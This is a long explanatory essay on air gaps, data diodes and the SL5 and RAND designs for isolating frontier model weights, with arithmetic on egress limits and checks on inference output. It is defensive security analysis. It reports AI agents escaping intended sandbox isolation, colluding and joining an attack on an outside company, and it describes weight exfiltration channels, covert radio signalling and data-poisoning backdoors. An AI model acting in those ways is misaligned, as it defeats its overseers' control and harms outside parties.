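In 2019 NASA's inspector general reported that an attacker had entered the network of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds and operates spacecraft, through a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that someone had attached without authorisation. The attacker went undetected for about ten months and took roughly 500 megabytes of data. The laboratory did not have a complete inventory of the devices on its network, and it had not properly separated the outside partners who shared its gateway. NASA's Johnson Space Center, which manages crewed missions, disconnected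 from the gateway because it feared that the attacker might move into its own systems.

The laboratory's network was not classified. In December 2018, the Defense Department's inspector general published an audit of classified networks, based on visits to five sites that held technical information about ballistic missile defence. Some sites had left server racks unlocked, failed to fix known software flaws, or failed to encrypt and monitor classified data on removable media. The public version does not describe any resulting attacks. Unlocked racks matter especially for diodes because their guarantee depends on physical protection.

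People who make unapproved connections often do not intend to help an attacker. In 2023, senior enlisted sailors on the USS *Manchester*, an American warship, secretly installed a Starlink satellite antenna for private Wi-Fi and kept it running for months. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they connected it to the ship's operational networks, but a single cable from a similar antenna to those networks would be enough to bypass the navy's guard.

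### What the public record leaves out

The public record is too thin and biased to conclude from these cases that attackers nearly always avoid diodes and guards. Malware on flash drives tends to spread to many computers, so antivirus companies obtain copies and publish what they find. People who leak documents to the public reveal their own breach, and prosecutors then describe it in court. If someone defeats a guard on a classified network, the few people who find out usually hold clearances and have good reason to keep quiet.

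The owner of an isolated network may never find out about a breach. If an attacker hides an encryption key in the last digits of valid position reports, the log will show properly checked transfers. Guard makers can also send fixes directly to their government customers, so a lack of public advisories is little evidence that their products have few flaws.

Even breaches of less secret systems may become public only through leaks. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) describes a reported intrusion into Cloud One, an Air Force computing platform that handles personnel, pay, logistics and maintenance data. Contractors reportedly discovered the intrusion while fixing a software flaw. According to one source, the intruders had used a flaw to reach the part of the platform that controls the rest. The Defense Department has not confirmed the attack, and one official said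 the reporting was "based on leaked information that shouldn't have gone out". These accounts do not show that anyone crossed a guard or reached a classified network.

The absence of publicly known cases proves little if each case is unlikely to become public. Suppose attackers had defeated guards on classified networks 20 times, and each case independently had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each case had a 20% chance of becoming public, that figure would be about 1%, and the absence of known cases would be strong evidence that there had not been 20.

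The chance that a failure would be published is unknown, but the secrecy around these devices suggests it is low. If it is 5%, hearing of no cases is less than three times as likely if there were no failures as it is if there were 20. Someone with other reasons to expect failures, such as the flaws in similar commercial products, therefore has little reason to change their mind.

### Senator Warner's account of Mythos

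In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. If literally true, this would be by far the most serious result for classified networks. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Warner attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

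Warner made the remark on June 11 at a hearing on AI and the economy. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a trade association, two think tanks and the AI Now Institute, and none from the NSA or Anthropic. Warner was also arguing for mandatory testing of powerful AI models before release, so he had a reason to choose a striking example. But he is well placed to receive such information, and he named a source who would know.

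An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos through Project Glasswing, the company's restricted programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The model had found some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

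An attacker who finds a flaw in a program on a classified network still has to reach the program, exploit the flaw, and get any stolen data out.

Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, also cautioned against the stronger reading. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes him as writing that "it would be a mistake to read that literally" and reports that he regretted not adding caveats. Joshi inferred that the result must have depended on combining Mythos with other tools under particular conditions. Straight Arrow also cites another outlet's report that the NSA's own testers had used Mythos in a red-team exercise, a simulated attack by an organisation on itself.

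In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), security specialist Jake Williams said that classified networks expose very little to outside attackers, who have to get onto the network before they can exploit anything. Another specialist, Adrian Sanabria, said that all the evidence since Mythos's release suggested that it needed an expert's direction to find significant flaws.

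Williams's objection is the stronger of the two, and it could be right even if the test was very successful. If the NSA's testers started Mythos on a computer inside each classified network, the model could have broken into one system after another without crossing any boundary. That would show that the software on those networks was vulnerable, but it would not be evidence that the guards around them had failed. If the testers instead started Mythos on the internet and it found its own way in, the boundaries failed too.

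The government has not said which of these happened, how many systems or what types were involved, what counted as breaking in, how much the human testers helped, or whether the model crossed any guard or diode. Warner's statement is therefore a reason to worry about how well classified networks withstand an attacker already inside, but it is not yet evidence that AI can defeat the devices between them.

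Attackers have gotten inside isolated networks before. Agent.btz reached a classified network on a flash drive, and Manning had an account on a classified network. An attacker does need a way in, as Williams says, but one careless use of a flash drive could have much worse consequences if almost every system behind the boundary is easy to take over.

### AI attackers and software boundaries

Later tests have weakened Sanabria's view that AI needs an expert's direction. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had not planted a way in, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The models' usual safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network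 on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Isolation has also failed between AI agents inside a company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a July 2026 test in which OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

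Both results concern software boundaries. The institute's simulated network had stronger security controls than its earlier ones, but the institute's announcement does not describe an attack on a diode. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, which are restricted environments created by software, but they all obtained software packages from the same internal service, which was not designed to keep its users from communicating. Under the strict definition of an air gap, the agents were never isolated from one another, because each had a two-way connection to that service.

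Hardware could have enforced the separation that OpenAI wanted if each agent had run on its own network, with a private copy of the software packages delivered through an inward diode. An agent could then have read the packages but could not have left anything for another agent to find. But OpenAI would have had to predict which packages the agents would need and send them in advance, because the agents could not have requested more. Separate networks and copies for more than a thousand agents would also have cost far more than a shared service.

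AI cannot send light through a fibre that does not exist, but it can make the other conditions for isolation harder to meet. A capable agent inside a network could search thousands of machines for a forgotten connection, and examine a guard's parser or a diode's proxies for flaws that human testers missed. The same agents could help the network's owner find these problems first, as Project Glasswing was meant to do. But the owner has to find and close every usable path, because an attacker needs only one.

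Isolation also slows an AI agent, which normally gives a command, looks at the result and then decides what to do next. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If an outside model could reach its target only through a flash drive, as in the GoldenJackal attacks, and someone carried the drive across and back once a day, the model would get one exchange a day. An attack that needed 200 exchanges would take more than six months, and losing the drive could end it.

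This delay disappears if the AI model is already on the isolated network. An attacker could try to smuggle in a small model, although it would need a suitable computer to run on. An AI company would use the isolated network to run its most capable models, so the model and the computers would already be there. Removing the internet connection would keep such a model from reaching outside systems but not from attacking the isolated network itself.

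AI also shortens the time owners have to fix flaws. Isolated networks often run old software because someone has to bring in each update by hand. In IANS's article, Aaron Turner recommends further isolating systems that cannot be updated as fast as AI can produce attacks. That advice is harder to apply to a guard, which has to accept files from the other side. On an American military link, any change to the guard also needs approval in advance. If an AI model finds a flaw in the guard's parser within hours and approval for the fix takes weeks, the navy has to choose between disconnecting its link and running it with a flaw that an attacker may also have found.

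## Designs for keeping frontier model weights on isolated networks

The navy's secrets are short enough to leak through the last digits of a few position reports. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) can fill a terabyte or more, which makes them much harder to leak through a narrow channel. Researchers have designed isolated networks for AI developers that rely on this difference in size, though the designs differ in which links they allow.

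### The argument for isolation

The argument has four premises:

1. The weights exist only on this network.
2. The network's only links to the outside are the ones its owner knows about.
3. Each of those links passes only the data it is supposed to pass.
4. Permitted data cannot carry the weights out in useful time.

If all four are true, no outsider can obtain a copy of the weights while they are still worth stealing. The weights exist only on this network, so a thief would have to send them out over a link the owner knows about, disguised as permitted data, and the transfer would take too long.

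This reasoning works only if "link" covers every way data can leave. A technician's portable drive, a radio signal from a power supply and a failed disk returned to the manufacturer can all carry data out. An owner who counts only network cables could satisfy all four premises and still lose the weights. "Useful time" also needs a definition. If rivals will have equally good models in two years, a leak that takes ten years does little harm.

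Preventing theft of the weights does not fully secure the model. A rival can train an imitation on the model's answers, a method called distillation, without obtaining the weights. A thief can also take the ideas behind the model. RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a model's architecture is far smaller than its weights, so an engineer could memorize it. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, says that such secrets may be only a few lines of code (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, covers that problem separately. A saboteur could also harm the model without taking anything out of the network.

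### What the premises require

Model weights are hard to keep on one network because ordinary work produces many copies and versions of them. Developers save partly trained versions so that a crash does not erase months of computing. They also make backups, versions adapted to particular tasks, and compressed versions that run on cheaper computers. In May 2025, Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A single forgotten copy outside the isolated network can leave the weights exposed, even if that network works perfectly. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists such extra copies among the ways to bypass a security system altogether.

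A developer has to start isolating a model's weights before training produces a version worth stealing. If it trains the model on its ordinary network and then moves the finished weights to an isolated one, it cannot be sure that nobody copied them before the move.

A developer could also keep the weights in special hardware that controls how anyone uses them. This would reduce the number of places where a usable copy could exist. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes this as a way to make theft substantially harder, but not as a complete solution.

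A network diagram alone is not enough for the owner to know every link. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, identifies three routes by which weights could leave a data centre: the main networks, the management networks and covert channels. Management networks, which administrators use to monitor and restart machines, are easy to overlook because they are not supposed to carry customer data.

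The owner also has to control removable media, staff and suppliers. The owner has to track every drive that enters until it is destroyed on site. No single employee should be able to copy the weights. Someone also has to inspect the equipment, because a hidden radio like the one Gleeson and Donovan built would add a link the owner never installed.

A link can restrict traffic to permitted data only if its filters and limits keep working after an attacker takes over the machines inside the network. The assumption that stealing the weights through the link would take a long time also depends on the model being much larger than the output its users need, and on how much output the owner allows.

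### How RAND defined Security Level 5

RAND, an American research organisation, based its 2024 report partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report identified 38 ways of attacking model weights, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, and set out five levels of protection. These range from Level 1, meant to stop amateurs, to Security Level 5 (SL5), meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

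RAND asked companies aiming for SL5 to begin work on completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, and hardware that can run inference (using a trained model to produce answers) without releasing the model's weights.

RAND treated inference differently because customers expect a model to be always online. Its 2024 report acknowledges that this limits how far a commercial developer can isolate its weights. But customers need only the model's output, and most work inside the company does not require reading the whole weight file. The developer can therefore put the weights behind an interface that answers requests but has no command for copying them.

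Such an interface still runs on a computer that an attacker might take over. According to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for the two highest levels when it is available. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so even the machine's administrator cannot read it.

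RAND's 2024 report set these goals without specifying a network that would meet them. Two later proposals do so, in incompatible ways.

### The SL5 draft and its weight enclaves

The SL5 Task Force, part of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, published the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft covers only the requirements that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The task force updated the text on June 4 but kept the version number, 0.1, and the main network rules (SL5 Task Force, 2026).

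The designs are meant to withstand an attack by roughly 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's existing infrastructure. The main intended user is a company whose models are close to automating AI research. Such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it might accept a network that no customer can reach.

The draft calls this the SL5 Network and prohibits all external network connections. The network can still span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, if every site meets the full physical requirements. The ban applies to employees working from home and to suppliers who want to monitor the cooling system remotely.

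Inside the SL5 Network are weight enclaves, the only places where systems touch the weights directly. Four rules define them:

- Each enclave stays within one facility, and no network cable may directly join two enclaves.
- Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there.
- Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave.
- Any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media.

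Training, inference, adaptation to new tasks and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) all need the weights, so they happen inside an enclave. Less capable models stay outside, on the wider SL5 Network.

The harder case is an AI agent that writes and runs its own experiments. The agent's weights need the strictest protection, but its code is new every time, and nobody could review all of it by hand. Thiergart and colleagues split the work like this:

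1. A researcher in a secured office sends the agent a task over the SL5 Network.
2. The model runs inside the enclave and produces a plan or some code.
3. Software in the enclave removes whatever the researcher does not need, such as the model's intermediate reasoning, to save bandwidth.
4. The code leaves through the capped link and runs in a confined environment on the wider network, with few privileges.
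5. The results return to the enclave, and the agent plans its next step.

If the experiment produces a better training method, the new training code must be tested and signed before it enters the enclave, because it needs direct access to the weights. The same rule prevents a researcher from opening an interactive session in the enclave to try something out.

The weight enclaves that the draft calls "air-gapped" are isolated only from the outside world. Requests and code enter from the rest of the SL5 Network over a network connection, and answers leave over one. An attacker who controls a machine on that network can therefore send requests to an enclave and collect whatever the cap lets through.

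Such an attacker could slowly assemble a copy of the weights on the wider network, where the rules are looser. The outer air gap would still protect the copy, but the enclave's cap would not, and someone could copy the weights to a drive. The cap therefore has to be low enough to protect the enclave against the wider network too.

### Signed code and the limits of approval

A signature shows that somebody approved a program, but not what several approved programs can do together. For example, one signed program might move a block of weights into working memory, another might compress the contents of that memory, and a third might send them out as results. Each has a legitimate use, but an attacker who controls the computer that issues the commands could run them in that order to send out the weights.

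Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and describe two possible defences. The chip could block any unapproved sequence of operations. Alternatively, engineers could combine many small operations into a few large programs and check that these cannot leak data, separately or together. It is uncertain whether either approach will work for ordinary training and research, and commercial chips do not yet prevent these attacks.

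The draft also requires each AI accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model, to control its own memory so that a compromised host computer cannot read it. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, this protection depends partly on the host's main processor, and NVIDIA does not design the protection to resist physical attacks. New features take years to reach a finished chip, so developers would have to persuade manufacturers to add this protection well before they need the hardware.

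The hardware cap does not depend on any of these defences working, so a hostile program that evaded every monitor could still send no more data than the hardware allows. The task force has not yet chosen a figure for the cap, and acknowledges that the cap is useful only while the weights are much larger than the outputs people need.

### People, buildings and self-certification

The task force adapts many of its physical security rules from the standards for rooms that hold the most secret US intelligence. The entrances have double doors that admit one person at a time. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present whenever anyone is inside, and operations on the weights need approval from two people. Nobody may bring in a wireless device.

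A computer's circuits emit weak radio signals that vary with what it is doing, and the draft raises the possibility that an advanced model could control these signals to communicate. It therefore specifies shielded racks for the machines that run protected models. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, over a wide range of frequencies. The task force is still considering whether a weaker specification would do.

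A company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that developers may need government help. Even government vetting would not be enough on its own, since Manning and Teixeira both held clearances. Requiring two people for each operation is probably more useful, because it would have made it harder for either leaker to act alone.

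The company's chief security officer, or a site security manager, certifies that a facility meets the rules. American military links need outside approval because a failure could affect others, and the same reasoning applies to a model that could harm the public if stolen. The task force lists the value of self-certification as an open question, and the answer will largely determine how much people outside the company can learn from an "SL5" label.

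### Encrypted links between sites

For short distances, such as between neighbouring buildings, the draft requires enclave traffic to run through a hardened or alarmed conduit even if the traffic is encrypted. An SL5 Network with sites in different cities has to rely mainly on encryption between them, because its owner cannot guard every metre of cable.

Each site has network encryptors, which encrypt everything going out and decrypt everything coming in. The draft requires at least two in a row on every connection, made by different suppliers, so that an eavesdropper who finds a flaw in one still has to get through the other. Both must be validated at Level 3 or above under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Government contractors can sometimes obtain encryptors that the NSA has certified to a higher standard.

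As with a guard's filters, the second device adds little if both fail for the same reason. Two suppliers are unlikely to make the same programming mistake, but they may use the same mathematical methods, and a weakness in those methods would affect both devices.

That possibility became more pressing on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased AI models. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

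An encryptor typically uses public-key algorithms to let the two ends prove their identity and agree on a secret key, then uses a symmetric cipher to encrypt the traffic with that key. Anthropic and OpenAI recommend moving to the US post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Those standards replace public-key algorithms, so the weaknesses are probably in those algorithms, but the companies have not confirmed this.

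AES, the most common symmetric cipher, has no publicly known weakness that would expose a link encrypted with it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July 2026, describes a new attack that applies only to versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher uses.

If the weaknesses do let attackers recover public-key secrets or forge signatures, and if an SL5 Network uses the affected algorithms, the consequences would extend well beyond the links between sites:

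| Where the SL5 draft relies on cryptography | What an attacker might be able to do |
|---|---|
| Encryptors between sites | read or alter traffic, even through two devices |
| Signed code in the enclave | make a malicious program look approved |
| Proof of an accelerator's identity | pass off a fake or altered chip as genuine |
| Encrypted drives between enclaves | read a stolen drive, if an affected algorithm protects its key |

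The drive may be the most serious case because it can hold a complete copy of the weights. The traffic between sites contains valuable research data and model output, but the cap on each enclave should prevent that traffic from containing the whole model.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they could decrypt later. Someone who steals an encrypted drive can likewise keep it until a way to decrypt it exists. The owner of an SL5 Network therefore has to choose encryption that will stay secure for as long as the weights are worth protecting.

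The owner could reduce this risk by using unrelated algorithms in the two encryptors, at least one of them post-quantum, although the draft asks only for different manufacturers. If there are only a few sites, couriers could also deliver secret keys by hand, so that the link does not need a public-key algorithm to agree on them. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency wants operators to be able to replace algorithms easily.

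Signature algorithms are hardest to replace in the chips themselves. The draft requires accelerators to verify their firmware, the low-level software that controls them, using keys that the manufacturer builds into the hardware. If the signature algorithm is later broken, the owner may be unable to replace it. The NSA has warned of the same problem with some equipment that agencies are buying now. A broken algorithm would not affect a diode's one-way property, which does not depend on cryptography.

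Even before the December announcement, Thiergart and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could secure a long-distance link against a state, however many encryptors the link had. If nobody can, training one model across several sites might require couriers to carry large updates between them, perhaps once a day, which could make such training impractical. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also identifies training across several data centres as a separate threat in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

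### RAND's secure inference data centres

In 2025 Thiergart asked whether inference could continue at all at SL5. Under the SL5 draft, it can continue for people and AI agents inside the network. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

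RAND's design divides each facility into strictly separated realms and uses diodes and formally verified protocols to control how data moves between them. It omits every feature the facility does not need, so that there is less to attack and less to verify.

Suppose an emergency planner wants to know which hospitals to evacuate before a flood. The request and the answer could travel through these components as follows, though RAND's own design may arrange the steps differently.

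1. The planner writes a request at a terminal outside the facility.
2. An intake machine checks who sent it and converts it to a fixed format, with a maximum length and a reference number.
3. The request crosses an inward diode.
4. A small program on the inside checks the format again and passes the request to the realm that holds the weights.
5. The model writes an answer. It cannot search the internet for the latest river levels, so the planner has to include them in the request.
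6. The answer moves to an output realm, which checks its format and length and enforces the limit on outgoing data.
7. The answer crosses an outward diode, and a machine outside uses the reference number to return it to the planner.

A pair of opposed diodes forms a two-way link, so keeping the weights inside depends on the output realm and its limit. A formal proof could show that every answer passes through that realm, but not that an answer has no stolen data hidden in its wording.

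RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make these facilities unsuitable for general use. Steve Comer of RAND and the safety engineer William Young made similar choices for a secure AI data centre in their March 2026 presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They chose intermittent service that tolerates delay, custom equipment, very few people on site and "no networking". A dedicated one-way line might be compatible with the "no networking" rule, or requests might arrive on discs.

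Intermittent service would suit an analyst who can wait until the next morning, but it would be much less suitable for the flood planner, who has follow-up questions and may have only a few hours. Anyone building such a centre for emergency response would have to decide how much delay is acceptable before choosing the links.

RAND says these facilities can be built today with proven technologies, but also recommends that interested organisations start with detailed design and prototypes. Although diodes, verified software and secure buildings all exist, nobody has publicly shown that together they can protect a frontier model while it serves real users, and a design can fail at the interfaces between proven parts.

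RAND's facility protects only the copy of the weights inside it. Those weights come from a training site, and the diodes don't help if an attacker has already copied them there. The SL5 draft is better here because it applies the same rules to a model from training to use.

### Two meanings of Security Level 5

The designs allow different links and serve different people:

| Design and boundary | Permitted link | Direction | What crosses | Who is served |
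|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2024 goals, for inference | a hardened interface with limited bandwidth | both ways | requests and answers | potentially customers as well as staff |
| SL5 draft, edge of the whole network | no network link | inward, for screened data | training data, code and other material | nobody outside |
| SL5 draft, between sites | a link with two encryptors | both ways | research data and model output | staff at other approved sites |
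| SL5 draft, edge of a weight enclave | a link with a hardware cap on output | both ways | requests and signed code in, limited output out | staff and AI agents on the SL5 Network |
| SL5 draft, between enclaves | encrypted physical media | either way | weights and large training updates | the developer's other enclaves |
| RAND's inference data centre | diodes and verified protocols | one way per diode | requests in, answers out | national security users, emergency responders and pilot projects |

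The SL5 draft forbids the external links that RAND's inference design depends on. If a planner's request reaches the model over a wire from another organisation's network, the facility breaks the draft's most basic network rule, however good its diodes are. Yet RAND also describes its facilities as Security Level 5 (SL5). The term originally described the attackers a system should withstand, and the two designs are meant to withstand the same attackers in different ways. A company that says it has reached SL5 therefore also needs to say which links it allows.

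A developer could use both designs by training a model on an SL5 Network and then carrying a copy to a separate inference centre on an encrypted drive. The weights would then be on both networks, so the developer would have to show that each is adequately isolated, since an attacker could target the weaker one. If the inference centre's output limit were too high, for instance, the training network's air gap would not protect the weights.

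### Screening the data that comes in

A network that nobody can reach from outside still needs a great deal from outside. AI researchers use new training data, software and scientific papers, and any of these could carry an attack. For ordinary malicious software, the developer can use the methods that guards use. AI adds content that is harmless to a computer but harmful to a model:

- Poisoned training data teaches a model something its developer did not intend, such as inserting a security flaw whenever a certain phrase appears.
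- A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.
- An adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause a model to misread it, such as an altered picture.

In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues require all external data to go first to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems, where automated tools screen text, code, images, audio and video. Data that passes can move inside. Data that the tools flag or cannot process goes into quarantine, where people review either all of it or a sample large enough to check how well the tools work.

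The draft does not specify how approved data gets from the staging area to the internal systems. An inward diode would move large datasets quickly, but if the staging area is also connected to the internet, the SL5 Network would no longer have an air gap in the strict sense. Moving the data on drives would preserve the air gap between transfers but require its own controls.

The larger problem is recognising an attack, because no schema describes which training text will make a model behave badly. A poisoned document can consist entirely of ordinary text or working code. Thiergart and colleagues say the best current defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They call for more research and are unsure whether it will produce a solution.

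Human review cannot make up for this, because reviewers mainly see what the tools have flagged. Suppose a developer wants to import 10 million documents, and an attacker has planted 2,500 poisoned ones among them. The tools catch 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flag one harmless document in a thousand. Reviewers then receive about 12,250 documents, which would take one person about six months at five minutes each. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, the 250 poisoned documents that the tools missed still get through.

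An attacker may not need to control a large share of the training data to plant a backdoor in a model. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used about 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. The models produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. A backdoor that makes a much larger model do something subtle may be harder to plant.

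The draft also requires developers to record which version of the tools screened each item, so that they can recheck old data when the tools improve. Rechecking is useful for data that nobody has used yet. But if a new tool finds poisoned items in data that a model has already trained on, the developer also has to work out what the model learned from them, and may have to retrain it.

Poisoned data could also help an attacker steal the weights by training the model to hide stolen data in its answers. The hardware cap is designed for this situation, since it limits outgoing data whether or not the model is hostile. The developer has no comparable protection against sabotage. If a model has learned to write flawed security software, the damage occurs inside the network, and limiting outgoing data will not prevent it.

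## How much could leave through the permitted output

A model's answers have to reach someone, so its owner can restrict the output but cannot block it. Any channel that carries answers could also carry pieces of the weights, much as the navy's position reports could carry pieces of a key. The case for isolation depends on this leak being too slow to be useful, which can be checked with simple arithmetic.

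An egress limit caps how much data may leave a network in a given time, whether or not an attack has been detected. One example is the hardware cap on a weight enclave in the SL5 draft.

### The arithmetic for a one-terabyte model

Suppose the weights take up W bytes and the cap lets r bytes leave each second. An attacker who can compress the weights by a factor c, and can use a share f of the allowance, needs a time of

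T = W / (c × f × r).

The worst case for the owner is f = 1, where the attacker uses the whole allowance.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each one takes 17 bits to identify, or roughly two bytes. An answer of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) therefore takes about 2 kilobytes. The table assumes that each person receives 10 such answers a day and that the traffic is perfectly even.

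| Cap | Data per day | People served | Time to send 1 TB of weights | Time after sixteenfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6 MB per second | 1 TB | 50 million | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 86 GB | 4.3 million | 12 days | 17 hours |
| 10 KB per second | 864 MB | 43,000 | 1,157 days | 72 days |
| 1 KB per second | 86 MB | 4,300 | 32 years | 2 years |

A large public service that emits a terabyte of text a day could in principle leak its own one-terabyte model in a day. A research enclave capped at 10 kilobytes a second would need more than three years to leak the same model, but only 72 days if the attacker first compressed the weights sixteenfold. That much compression leaves half a bit per weight instead of eight, so the copy would probably work less well than the original, though an attacker with enough computing power could try to repair it with further training.

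Researchers use far more output than ordinary customers. One who directs several AI agents might take a million tokens, or 2 megabytes, out of the enclave every day. A cap of 10 kilobytes a second could serve 432 such people if they worked around the clock in shifts, but only 144 if they all worked the same eight hours. The same cap could support 50 agents each writing 100 tokens a second. That is enough for a research group that works in text, but a one-megabyte picture would use up the allowance for 100 seconds.

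If the weights lose their value after two years and the attacker can compress them sixteenfold, the cap has to be about 1 kilobyte a second. At that rate, the output would serve 14 of these researchers in an eight-hour day.

### The 2024 proposal

Ryan Greenblatt made the case for such caps in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Greenblatt expected the size of a model and the total size of everything it would write over its lifetime to be closer than they look. He reasoned that if customers wanted vastly more text from a model than it had read in training, the developer would usually do better to spend more on training a better model.

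Under a common rule for efficient training, a model reads about 20 tokens for each of its weights. Suppose it then writes the same number for its users. At 17 bits per token, that output comes to 340 bits per weight, about 42 times the size of a model that stores each weight in 8 bits. A cap that allowed so much output would not protect the weights for the model's whole lifetime, so Greenblatt proposed compressing the answers:

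1. An outer data centre receives a request and passes it to an inner one, which holds the strong model.
2. The strong model writes an answer.
3. The inner centre compresses the answer with the help of a weaker model, one whose theft would matter much less.
4. The outer centre has an identical copy of the weaker model. It uses this copy to restore the answer, then sends the answer to the user.

The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses about −log₂(p) bits to encode a token to which the weaker model gave probability p. A token given a probability of 99% takes 0.014 bits, one given 50% takes 1 bit, and one given 0.1% takes about 10 bits. The better the weaker model predicts the strong model's output, the fewer bits have to cross the boundary.

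Greenblatt thought the average might fall to 0.1 bits per token. The lifetime output in the example would then be 2 bits per weight, a quarter of the model's size. In an accompanying experiment with small open models, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token, but the results suggested that reaching 0.1 would take further measures.

The proposal also keeps the model's intermediate reasoning inside and has several independent devices count the outgoing data. Another measure is to regularly shuffle the order of the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces an attacker copied on different days would not fit together without extra work.

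Greenblatt, who disclaimed expertise in security, gave a 25% chance that the scheme could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. Greenblatt later found the scheme somewhat less compelling because developers had turned to smaller models, which take less time to steal.

### Egress limits at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place around its model weights. Its security systems can block a transfer when outgoing traffic is unusual. In the long term, the company aims to set the limit so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It said setting limits also had the benefit of forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

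In February 2026 Anthropic listed these controls first among its notable protections for the weights, which it described as "multi-terabyte". It claimed only that they make a large theft slower and easier to detect. The protections as a whole did not cover state-backed attackers, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights, so they fell well short of SL5. Anthropic gave no figure for the limit in either document, so outsiders cannot place it in the table above.

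By October 19, 2026, Anthropic had also built a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. This kind of check can also limit theft, although Anthropic's *Previous goals* states that the project was originally meant to detect a model that an attacker had modified.

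### Checking that answers came from the model

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Running the same model again with the same request and seed should produce the same answer. A hostile server that hides data in its answers has to pick some tokens that differ from the ones this rerun would produce.

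*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence based on this. A gateway records every request, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server randomly samples these records and compares each token with the one the model should have chosen. Because the answer already exists, the server can check all the tokens in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating them.

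Exact agreement is impossible in practice. Computers round numbers, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so two nearly tied tokens can change places. Only about 2% of tokens in the experiments could vary in this way, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep any changes within that variation.

If the checker would accept k different tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂(k) bits, however ingenious the attacker is. Where it would accept only one, the attacker can send nothing there. If 2% of positions had two acceptable tokens and the rest had one, an answer could carry an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with 17 bits for an unrestricted choice.

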